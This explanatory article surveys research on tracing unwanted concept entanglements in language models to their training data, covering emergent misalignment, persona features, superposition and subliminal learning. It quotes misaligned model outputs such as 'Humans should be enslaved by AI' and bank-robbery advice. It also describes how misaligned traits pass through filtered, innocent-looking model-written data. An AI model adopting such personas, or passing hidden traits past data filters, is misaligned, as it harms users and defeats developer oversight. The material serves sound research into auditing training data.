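# Tracing unwanted concept entanglements in AI models back to their training data

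## What an unwanted concept entanglement is

Training a language model on examples of one thing often changes how it handles another. An unwanted concept entanglement is a link between two concepts that should be independent, so that training or evoking the first changes how strongly the second appears. For example, a model trained to have a playful personality may begin to mention goblins in answers on any topic. Much of the later research follows from a more serious case, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025. They had trained a model to write insecure code, and it became hostile in conversations unrelated to code.

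Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, meaning that they continued training the finished model on a small new dataset of 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with some Python, and the answer contains a security hole that the user did not request and the assistant does not mention. As intended, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to the press release for the later journal version, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But it also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, one reply included "Humans should be enslaved by AI", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent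 misalignment.

Two control datasets help locate the cause. One kept the prompts but replaced the answers with secure code, and the model trained on it showed no misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Fine-tuning on Python therefore does not cause the misalignment by itself. The other control kept the insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for vulnerable code for educational purposes. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), these models still write insecure code at about the same rate but answer ordinary questions normally. The misalignment seems to come more from bad answers to innocent requests than from the code itself. The quantity and variety of examples also matter. The Decoder reports little misalignment with 500 unique examples and a strong effect with 6,000.

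Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% rate comes from eight questions the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein did reproduce the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both of two training runs, and both models have more than 200 billion parameters. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational control dataset and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, which shows that the standard questions can miss an existing link.

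Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each dataset had this effect, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

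### Activations, features and gradients

Describing such a link more exactly requires looking inside the model. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes an activation for that token, which is a list of numbers, usually several thousand long.

Many recognisable concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and researchers call such a direction a feature. A probe is a direction fitted to examples to measure one chosen concept. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built a probe for the expertise that a model attributes to its user. They wrote sentences in which the user sounds like an expert and others in which the user sounds like a beginner, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the second average from the first to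 get a vector e. For a new text with activation h, the expertise score is the projection h · e / ‖e‖, the distance that h reaches along e.

A probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept, so researchers usually check the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs and watching the output. In a simulated hiring task, Fuentes and Mueller found that adding e raised the share of candidates whom Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and that subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. The direction is plainly related to judgements of competence. Steering works better for some concepts than others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to behaviours that a single straight direction approximates badly.

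A researcher has to name a concept before fitting a probe for it, but not before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. People then work out what a direction stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million directions for one layer of GPT-4o. Dictionaries have to be large because models appear to store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition.

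For each training example, the training procedure computes a loss L, which is high when the model gives the desired text a low probability. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up). Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. A training step moves the parameters θ in the opposite direction, to θ − η∇L, where η is a small step size. The model uses the same parameters for every topic, so a step that improves its answer to one example also changes its behaviour on other topics.

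### Two senses of entanglement

Researchers use "entanglement" and its near-synonyms for two things. In the behavioural sense, A and B are entangled if training or prompting the model to do A changes how often it does B. In the representational sense, they are entangled if the model's directions for A and B overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine similarity a · b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

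Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest demonstration of the behavioural sense in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented characters that each have two unrelated habits. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their human friends. They trained models on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text, and the models showed neither habit afterwards. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only the first habit, such as the duck style. The second habit also appeared, in 23% to 93% of the relevant answers depending on the character and the model. Models fine-tuned without first being trained on the documents picked up only the first habit. Using a system prompt instead of fine-tuning to elicit the first habit also brought out the second in roughly half of the answers.

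The two senses sometimes occur together. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) constructed directions for 32 scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. They shifted a word's activation along one scale and asked the model to rate the word on the others. Those ratings shifted too, and by more where the cosine similarity between the two scales was higher. This result does not establish that overlap explains every behavioural link, or that measuring angles between directions would reveal them all.

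Hahm and colleagues tested that idea on their own models. Steering along the direction for the first habit also produced the second, as expected if the directions overlapped. They then removed the steering vector's component along the second habit's direction. The second habit still appeared about as often as before, in up to 60% to 80% of answers depending on the character. This removes only the linear overlap between two directions that the team extracted from averages, so more complicated shared structure may remain. But a small cosine similarity does not prove that two behaviours are independent.

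An entanglement inside a model also doesn't always produce a visible difference in its answers. Fuentes and Mueller added phrases such as "I'm a woman" to professional questions, then measured the model's internal expertise score and the reading level of its answers. Race and gender shifted the internal score but left reading level largely unchanged, while socioeconomic status shifted both. Reading level may be a crude measure of unequal treatment, since the same direction did alter decisions in the hiring experiment when the researchers intervened on it.

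Associations measured by questioning a model, without access to its activations, may also fail to predict its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) forced eight models to guess social status from Chilean surnames, and separately had them score applicants whose files differed only in the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to be "high status" than common ones, but scored the applicants almost identically. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.2, which with so few models is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) reported a similar result for word embeddings, the fixed word vectors that preceded today's models, finding positive correlations only in very restricted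 settings.

Anyone investigating an entanglement should therefore decide early which sense they are investigating. Complaints about deployed models are nearly always about behaviour. An internal direction can be a sensitive measure of that behaviour, but the investigator has to show in each case that the direction tracks it.

### Why "unwanted" is a judgement

A link can fit either sense without being a fault. A model should associate "doctor" with "hospital", because it would understand less without that link, but it should not associate "doctor" with "man". Both associations can arise from the way words appear together in human writing, and models learn these patterns indiscriminately. When Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the positions of 360 words along their 32 directions with survey ratings by Americans, the correlations ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8.

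Fuentes and Mueller offer a usable criterion for their own case. An attribute is irrelevant to competence if, with profession and education held constant, it should not change a rational assessor's estimate of the person's expertise. Gender, race and income are irrelevant by that test, while being a child is relevant. Holding education constant answers the objection that income correlates with education in the population. The criterion still requires a judgment about what should change the estimate, which measurement cannot settle.

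Behaviour that spreads beyond the training examples can also be wanted. Developers fine-tune models so that they generalise from a few thousand examples to millions of unforeseen questions, and a developer who trains a model to be honest about medicine will be pleased if it also becomes honest about tax. Anyone trying to break a link therefore has to state which link is unwanted and which neighbouring links to keep. For example, a repair that removes the link between "doctor" and "man" has failed if it also removes the link between "doctor" and "hospital".

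### Training stages and what counts as data

Developers build a chat model in stages, and the thing one would search for a source changes from stage to stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The training data are documents, largely from the web, and the model learns to predict the next token in them. Hahm and colleagues imitated this stage with their stories and encyclopedia entries about Ducky.

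In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are prompt-response pairs. The loss commonly covers only the response, as it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's replication. The prompts still matter, since Betley's educational control differed from the harmful dataset only in what the user asked.

Preference training teaches a model through the differences between responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example consists of a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to people's comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. With either method, if the accepted responses happen to be slightly more flattering than the rejected ones, the model can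 learn flattery even when no single response in the dataset looks wrong.

Reinforcement learning in general does not need pre-written responses. The model answers prompts, a grader gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The data then include the prompts, the model's answers and the rewards. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and emergent misalignment followed. The grader was a language model with written instructions. Someone who searched only human-written documents for the origin of the misalignment would miss the grader's instructions, which were the decisive factor.

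The output of one training stage can also become training data for another. Developers often sample answers from a model and use them as SFT data for the same model or a different one. Dubiński and colleagues, for instance, filled a benign chat dataset with responses from GPT-4.1. A habit that a model learned from a reward in one round can therefore show up in the next round's SFT data, in examples that look ordinary.

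### What the source of an entanglement is

A source of a link is any part of the training data without which training would have produced a weaker link. This definition is counterfactual because it compares the actual model with one trained without that data, which usually does not exist.

Text that resembles the behaviour did not necessarily cause it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution identifies documents that support an output, whether or not the model trained on them, so it would be the same for any model that produced the same words. A contributive attribution depends on whether the output would have changed if the document had been absent from training. *ContextCite* (2024), which studies documents in the prompt instead of training data, gives an example in which a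 model misreads a document and states something false. Nothing supports the statement, even though the document caused it.

In practice, it is easy to confuse what a feature represents with where the model learned it. Wang and colleagues found an SAE feature that is more active in misaligned models, and steering along it causes or suppresses misalignment. The passages that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain from fan fiction. OpenAI writes in its summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), that the model learned the pattern from data describing bad behaviour. That is plausible, but strong activation reflects how the finished model processes a passage, and is good evidence of what the feature represents. To show that the model learned the pattern from these passages,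 researchers would have to train a model without them.

Under this definition, a source is a set of training data, and each item in it may look harmless on its own. Hahm and colleagues trained a model on some documents that paired the duck style with discouraging friendships, and on others that paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. They checked that no document linked ducks to whisky. After they fine-tuned the model on the duck style alone, it recommended whisky in 64% of the relevant answers. The definition also covers redundant data. If either of two sets is enough to create a link, removing only one changes little, so only the two together count as a source.

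Chance also affects how strong a link turns out to be. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, three of the open models became significantly misaligned in one training run but not in the other, even though both runs used the same data, with different random seeds. "Would have produced a weaker link" therefore has to mean weaker on average over runs, and a single retrained model provides little evidence.

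Finally, the data that evoke a behaviour can differ from the data that created the link. The Ducky experiment separates the two by design. The documents link the habits, and the later question-and-answer pairs evoke them. Betley's experiment doesn't separate them. GPT-4o would not have turned hostile without the 6,000 coding tasks, so the tasks are a source of the hostility. But they contain no hostile conversation, and Wang and colleagues got a similar result by training with only a numerical reward, which they take as a hint that training activated a representation already present in the model. If they are right, the connection between careless code and contempt for humans formed during pretraining, and the coding tasks only activated it.

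## How training data ties concepts together

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how such connections form, and the data an investigator should examine depends on the explanation. Documents that mention two concepts together may create the link, in which case those are the documents to look for. The model may instead represent the two concepts in overlapping ways, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other. Fine-tuning may also bring out a character that the model learned in pretraining, in which case the text about that character is relevant. If another model wrote the training data, the connection may come from a trait of that model that no reader could find in the text.

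### Co-occurrence

If pretraining documents about A often go on to mention B, the model learns to give B a higher probability after A. Researchers can test this by counting how often terms appear together in the training text and comparing the counts with the finished model. Jack Merullo and colleagues did this in 2025 for subject-object pairs, such as a country and its capital. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Merullo's team found a threshold effect: once a subject and object appear together often enough, the model is more likely to represent the relation between them in a simple linear form.

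A correlation between counts and representations could have other causes, since frequent pairs differ from rare ones in many ways. Hahm and colleagues' experiments with the rubber duck character are stronger evidence, because the researchers wrote the documents themselves and could compare the result with models that weren't trained on them. The experiments also show that counting can miss a link. One model linked ducks to whisky through a third habit, and a search for texts containing both words would have found nothing.

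Counting also requires words that identify both concepts. These are easy to find for countries and capitals but hard to find for "careless code" and "contempt for humans". Minegishi and colleagues suggest that people often use heated language when discussing insecure code on informal forums, which could have linked the two concepts in pretraining. They offer this as an intuition and report no counts.

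### Overlapping features

Co-occurrence may also determine where a model places its features. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so when it represents more than d features, which is called superposition, some of them must overlap. Minegishi and colleagues show that in a toy network that represents six features with two neurons, features that are active together end up next to each other. They argue, with a short derivation, that the same kind of overlap causes emergent misalignment.

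An SAE rewrites an activation as h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. To keep the derivation simple, suppose that the same direction also measures the strength, so that fⱼ = dⱼ · h. Fine-tuning on insecure code rewards the model for strengthening the insecure-code feature, which shifts the activation along that feature's direction:

Δh ≈ α d_target

Here α sets the size of the shift. The strength of any other feature j then changes by

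Δfⱼ = dⱼ · Δh ≈ α (dⱼ · d_target)

If all directions have length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity. A perpendicular feature does not change, while a feature with a similarity of 0.2 to the target gains a fifth as much as the target. Minegishi and colleagues call this gradient spillover.

The derivation leaves out some complications. A real SAE counts a feature as active only above a threshold, so a small push may have no effect. The training examples are also code, while the symptoms appear in conversation, so the shift has to occur on conversational prompts too. The team checked for this shift in Gemma-2 2B. During fine-tuning, the activations on eight test questions such as "What is your wish?" moved quickly towards the insecure-code features but not towards the secure-code ones. The number of misaligned answers rose over the same period.

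To measure the overlap, they picked the 100 SAE features that best distinguish insecure from secure code, and another 100 that best distinguish toxic from harmless text. They then averaged the highest cosine similarities between the two groups. In Gemma-2 2B, the similarity was 0.209 between insecure-code and toxic features, and 0.047 between secure-code and toxic features. The same calculation on random directions in that model's 2,304 dimensions would give about 0.05, so secure code appears to be no closer to toxicity than chance. Wrong advice about health, careers and law was even closer to toxicity than insecure code was, at 0.254 to 0.280, while correct advice stayed near 0.05. However, "toxic" has a narrow meaning here, because the toxic features mostly promote swear words, whereas many misaligned answers are politely worded.

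If overlap causes misalignment, models with more overlap should become more misaligned. Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on each kind of code:

| Model | Similarity, insecure–toxic | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Similarity, secure–toxic | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 0.047 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 0.044 | 16 |
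| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 0.045 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 | 0.076 | 11 |

The prediction holds within the Gemma family but fails across families. Llama has by far the highest similarity but only a middling number of misaligned answers, and the correlation over all five models is close to zero. This may be partly because the three families' SAEs differ in size and design, so their similarities may not be comparable. The secure-code results are harder to explain this way. After training on secure code, Gemma-2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers at a similarity of 0.047, more than Llama gave after training on insecure code at a similarity of 0.303. Something other than overlap with toxic features must have contributed. Even within the Gemma family, which model gives more misaligned answers depends on the training data. After training on bad health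 advice, the 9B model gave more than the 2B model (546 against 297).

The team also used the geometry to choose which data to remove. They took a mixed pool of secure and insecure code, discarded the half whose activations lay closest to the toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a 34.5% drop. Removing a random half left 84. Filtering with a language model that rated each example for danger worked about as well as the geometric filter, leaving 59, though the team had told the model to look for hate, sexual content and criminal plans and to ignore code that was merely badly written. A model told to look for security holes might have done better. In Gemma-2 9B, the geometric filter lowered the count from 62 to 27, while random removal lowered it to 53.

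So overlap can be used to rank examples, but this doesn't show that it causes misalignment, because a filter that simply recognised insecure code would also help. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. They have not run the direct test, which would be to move the two groups of features closer together or further apart and see whether misalignment changes.

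### Characters learned in pretraining

Minegishi and colleagues chose in advance to measure toxic features, whereas Wang and colleagues searched all of an SAE's features for those that fine-tuning had changed. They trained the SAE on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text, then ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice. They chose 1,000 candidate features based on how much each feature's average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each candidate and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

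The strongest of the ten features, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. In chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play a role. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice, sarcastic dialogue in fan fiction, and scathing reviews.

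Wang and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the many kinds of character the model learns to imitate in pretraining. When the model is then fine-tuned to give wrong advice about cars, one way to lower the loss is to strengthen a character who would give such advice. That character also does other things, such as recommending bank robbery, so the model now does them too. This can happen even if no document mentions both cars and robbery.

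Other results fit this explanation. In its written reasoning before answering, the o3-mini model trained to give inaccurate answers sometimes said it had a "bad boy persona" or was "AntiGPT". Fine-tuning on the same bad advice made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the character probably doesn't come from safety training.

The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that they had misaligned with insecure code on secure code instead. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% misaligned. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, which suggests that the unrelated data suppressed the misaligned persona without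 undoing the habit of writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. Quick reversal also does not by itself favour personas over overlapping features as an explanation, because training that pushes activations along one direction could presumably push them back.

A single toxic persona does not fully explain the bad behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature makes it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature reduces its accuracy. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice strengthened two of the sarcasm features, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice strengthened a feature for understatement. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same mix of bad behaviour as any one feature produces. If the persona explanation is right, each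 dataset brings out its own mix of personas.

The toxic persona feature is useful for auditing data because it becomes more active before the model gives misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and found that the feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

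### Hidden signals in model-written data

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the meaning of the training examples doesn't seem to matter, contrary to what each explanation so far assumes. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had this "teacher" continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and punctuation, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on them. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect. The researchers call this kind of transmission subliminal learning.

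Misalignment can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code dataset and had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the rest. About 10% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students whose teachers were trained on secure or educational code. In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher solved school mathematics problems. They kept only the correct solutions that a judge model rated harmless, but 8% of the answers from a student trained on these solutions were still misaligned.

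Two results suggest that the effect does not come from subtle references to owls or to harm that the filters missed. First, the effect largely disappears when teacher and student come from different base models, although any capable model should be able to read a real reference. The one exception is that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o pass traits to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that these two began from the same parameters. Second, showing a model the same numbers in its prompt, without training on them, did not transmit the preference.

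A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both start from parameters θ₀, and the teacher takes one small training step εΔ_T towards preferring owls. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about εJΔ_T, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to the parameters. The student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference. Averaged over the inputs, that step is proportional to εJᵀJΔ_T, and its dot product with Δ_T is proportional to ε‖JΔ_T‖², which cannot be negative. So by imitating the teacher on numbers, the student also moves in a direction that increases its preference for owls, unless the dot product is zero. If the student starts from different parameters, the difference between the two starting models dominates its step, and the teacher's small change has little effect.

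Cloud and colleagues prove this for a single small step on the teacher's full output probabilities. Their experiments with language models use many steps on filtered samples, and the theorem does not estimate the size of the effect. But the researchers showed that the effect can be large in a small image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits with high accuracy, although it was trained only on random images and copied only outputs with no connection to digits.

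### Do particular numbers carry the signal?

The theorem doesn't identify what in the numbers carries the preference. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called token entanglement. A model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens but represents them in only a few thousand dimensions, so raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of some unrelated ones. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher model that favours owls will write "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learns to write "087" will come to favour owls.

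The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Telling the model "You love the number 23" raised the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. Prompts like this worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for seven. For most animals, the matching numbers were also more common in data from the teacher that preferred that animal. But when the researchers stopped the GPT-4.1 nano teacher that preferred owls from writing any token with a probability below 5%, which should exclude most entangled tokens, the student's success rate fell only from 60% to about 28%.

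Later work has weakened the explanation further. Having fewer dimensions than tokens does not force much overlap, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers greatly reduces the effect without changing their frequencies, so the order must carry much of the signal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Simon Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled, the students still picked up the preference. Schrodi's team traced the signal to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens.

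Blank and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations by a nearly constant vector. The vector makes the teacher favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way peculiar to that model. A student learns to reproduce these odd choices by acquiring a similar vector, and so also acquires a preference for cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the acquired preference. As the explanation predicts, students mostly picked up preferences for the animals whose vectors could steer the original model (rank correlation 0.75 across 16 animals), and preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no steering effect did not transfer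 at all.

In a direct comparison, steering vectors predicted transfer better than entangled tokens did. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with 30 different preferences in each of several categories and measured how every preference changed. Across twelve settings, their two scores built from entangled tokens had correlations of −0.13 to 0.44 with the actual transfer, while a score based on steering with the teacher's vector had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81.

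Zhao and Zhong also found that the student's trait often differs from the teacher's. In 75% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could make its student fonder of green than of emerald. An investigator who finds a model with an unexplained liking for green should therefore not look only for a teacher that liked green. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that earlier experiments, which only used teachers that loved something, cannot show whether students acquire the preference or just the concept, since a student might mention owls more often without having learned to like them.

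It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small correction to them. The rank of the correction determines how complex it can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for wolves passed on strongly at rank 32 but hardly at all at rank 2 or rank 512, and in their tests the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% when tested without one. Blank and colleagues likewise saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the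 company can tell whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same limitation.

### Where the explanations agree and compete

Many of these explanations are compatible. Co-occurrence in pretraining could place features near each other, and a persona could be a group of such features, since a stock villain's traits tend to appear in the same texts. Wang and colleagues did find that their ten features point in more similar directions than random features do. The vector that Blank and colleagues describe acts much like the shift Δh in the spillover derivation, because in both cases training moves activations along a direction that affects more than the examples require. Cloud and colleagues and Minegishi and colleagues both suggest that superposition could underlie subliminal learning, if the directions that the teacher's numbers activate happen to lie near the direction for owls.

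The explanations differ in how well they account for Betley's educational control, where insecure code caused no misalignment on the standard questions because the user had asked for it. The persona explanation fits this result easily, because someone who supplies a flawed example on request is not malicious. If misalignment spills over from an insecure-code feature, it should appear with or without the request, unless the request changes which features the training strengthens. Researchers could check whether it does by comparing activations on the same code with and without the educational request.

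The two explanations also differ on whether the content of the examples matters. Cloud and colleagues suggest that some reported cases of emergent misalignment may really be subliminal learning. This could apply to Wang's experiments with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o itself wrote the bad advice, so teacher and student had the same base. But Wang's team also produced misalignment in o3-mini using only a numerical reward. And Minegishi's team, drawing on Wang's datasets, got hundreds of misaligned answers from Gemma models, which do not share a base with GPT-4o. Hidden signals may add to emergent misalignment in some experiments, but they cannot be the general cause.

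For a particular dataset, an investigator could separate the two by having an unrelated model rewrite the responses while keeping their content the same. If the link remains after retraining on the rewritten responses, the content is probably responsible. If it disappears, the investigator should find out which model wrote the original data and what traits it had, since reading the examples more closely is unlikely to help.

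## Describing the entanglement and finding the training stage that produced it

An investigation usually starts with a complaint. In March 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that the word "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. This complaint is too vague to trace because it doesn't specify which conversations the users meant or how often the word would normally appear in them. The investigator first has to turn it into a query, a measurable quantity whose origin they want to find. One possible query is the share of answers that contain "goblin" when the model is given a fixed set of prompts.

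### Matched prompts

An entanglement is a link between A and B. To measure it, the investigator writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether A is present, records how often B appears in the answers to each version, and subtracts one rate from the other. A single rate would only measure how common B is.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this method on Tülu 3, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the data for every stage after pretraining. In one of the model's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, and 65% of the answers use a Python library called sympy. When the researchers added LaTeX to maths questions from elsewhere without changing the problems, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it cannot run Python and often made up the wrong output.

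A second model is a useful control because changing a prompt might make the question harder for any model. The same team rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises and gave both versions to Tülu 3 and Qwen2-7B. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B hardly changed, so the new style didn't make the questions harder in themselves.

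One pair of wordings is not enough to test for an entanglement. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They also found that putting earlier exchanges before a question weakened one of Tülu 3's unwanted behaviors, even when those exchanges displayed the behavior. The test prompts should therefore have the same system prompt and roughly the same conversation length as the conversations in the complaints.

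Prompts that differ too much from the situation in the complaint can miss the habit. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to reproduce the goblins in five versions of GPT-5. When the author asked GPT-5.5 ten times for a creature beginning with G, it chose the giraffe every time. It also mentioned no goblins in ten answers about what it would like to discuss in fantasy and adventure. But the habit consisted of creature metaphors in answers about other things, so a model can have it and still name a giraffe when asked for an animal. The author nonetheless took these results as evidence against training on human feedback as the cause.

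If B is rare, the investigator can use the probability of a fixed text as the query instead of counting sampled answers. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to two nearly identical sentences, such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". Since the sentences differ only in the property under study, the comparison removes most of the influence of topic and length. However, it covers only the sentences the investigator thought of.

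### Comparing checkpoints

Developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each training stage. Running the same matched prompts on every checkpoint shows when the link appeared. For checkpoint s, the strength of the link is

D_s = P_s(B with A) − P_s(B without A)

where P_s is the share of answers that contain B. The stage between two checkpoints changed the link by D_s − D_{s−1}, a difference of differences.

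Suppose, to take an invented case, that users complain of sailing metaphors whenever they ask an assistant to be encouraging. The investigator writes 1,000 questions, each with and without a request for encouragement, and runs them on four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Metaphors with the request | Metaphors without it | Difference D | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 2% | 1% | 1 point | |
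| After SFT | 5% | 3% | 2 points | +1 |
| After DPO | 17% | 4% | 13 points | +11 |
| After reinforcement learning | 20% | 8% | 12 points | −1 |

The link appears during DPO. With 1,000 answers per rate, the standard error of the +11 is about 1.6 points, so that change is very unlikely to be chance, though the +1 and −1 could easily be. With 50 answers per rate, the standard error would be about 7 points, and even the DPO result would be doubtful. These standard errors account only for the sampling of answers, not for variation between training runs.

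The last row shows why the separate rates are worth keeping. Reinforcement learning barely changed the difference between them, but it doubled the rate of metaphors in answers where nobody had asked for encouragement. With only the difference, we would miss that the habit was spreading.

The method requires checkpoints from different stages of training, including the base model, and companies rarely give outsiders access to them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) runs its main tests on two sizes of Tülu 3 and on OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute, because each comes with a base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning version. The study tests whether certain cues in a prompt have a larger effect on invented citations at later stages, which is the same difference of differences.

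Different behaviours change at different stages of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, tracks how the largest one handles a set of command-line tasks over the course of training. At some checkpoints, the model got stuck repeating the same interrupt command. Reinforcement learning changed the form of these loops but not their frequency, and SFT then removed almost all of them. The model's habit of waiting for the terminal to catch up appeared during reinforcement learning. Its overall success rate rose from 37.8% partway through training to 70.2% at release, but that score alone would not have shown which stage produced either change.

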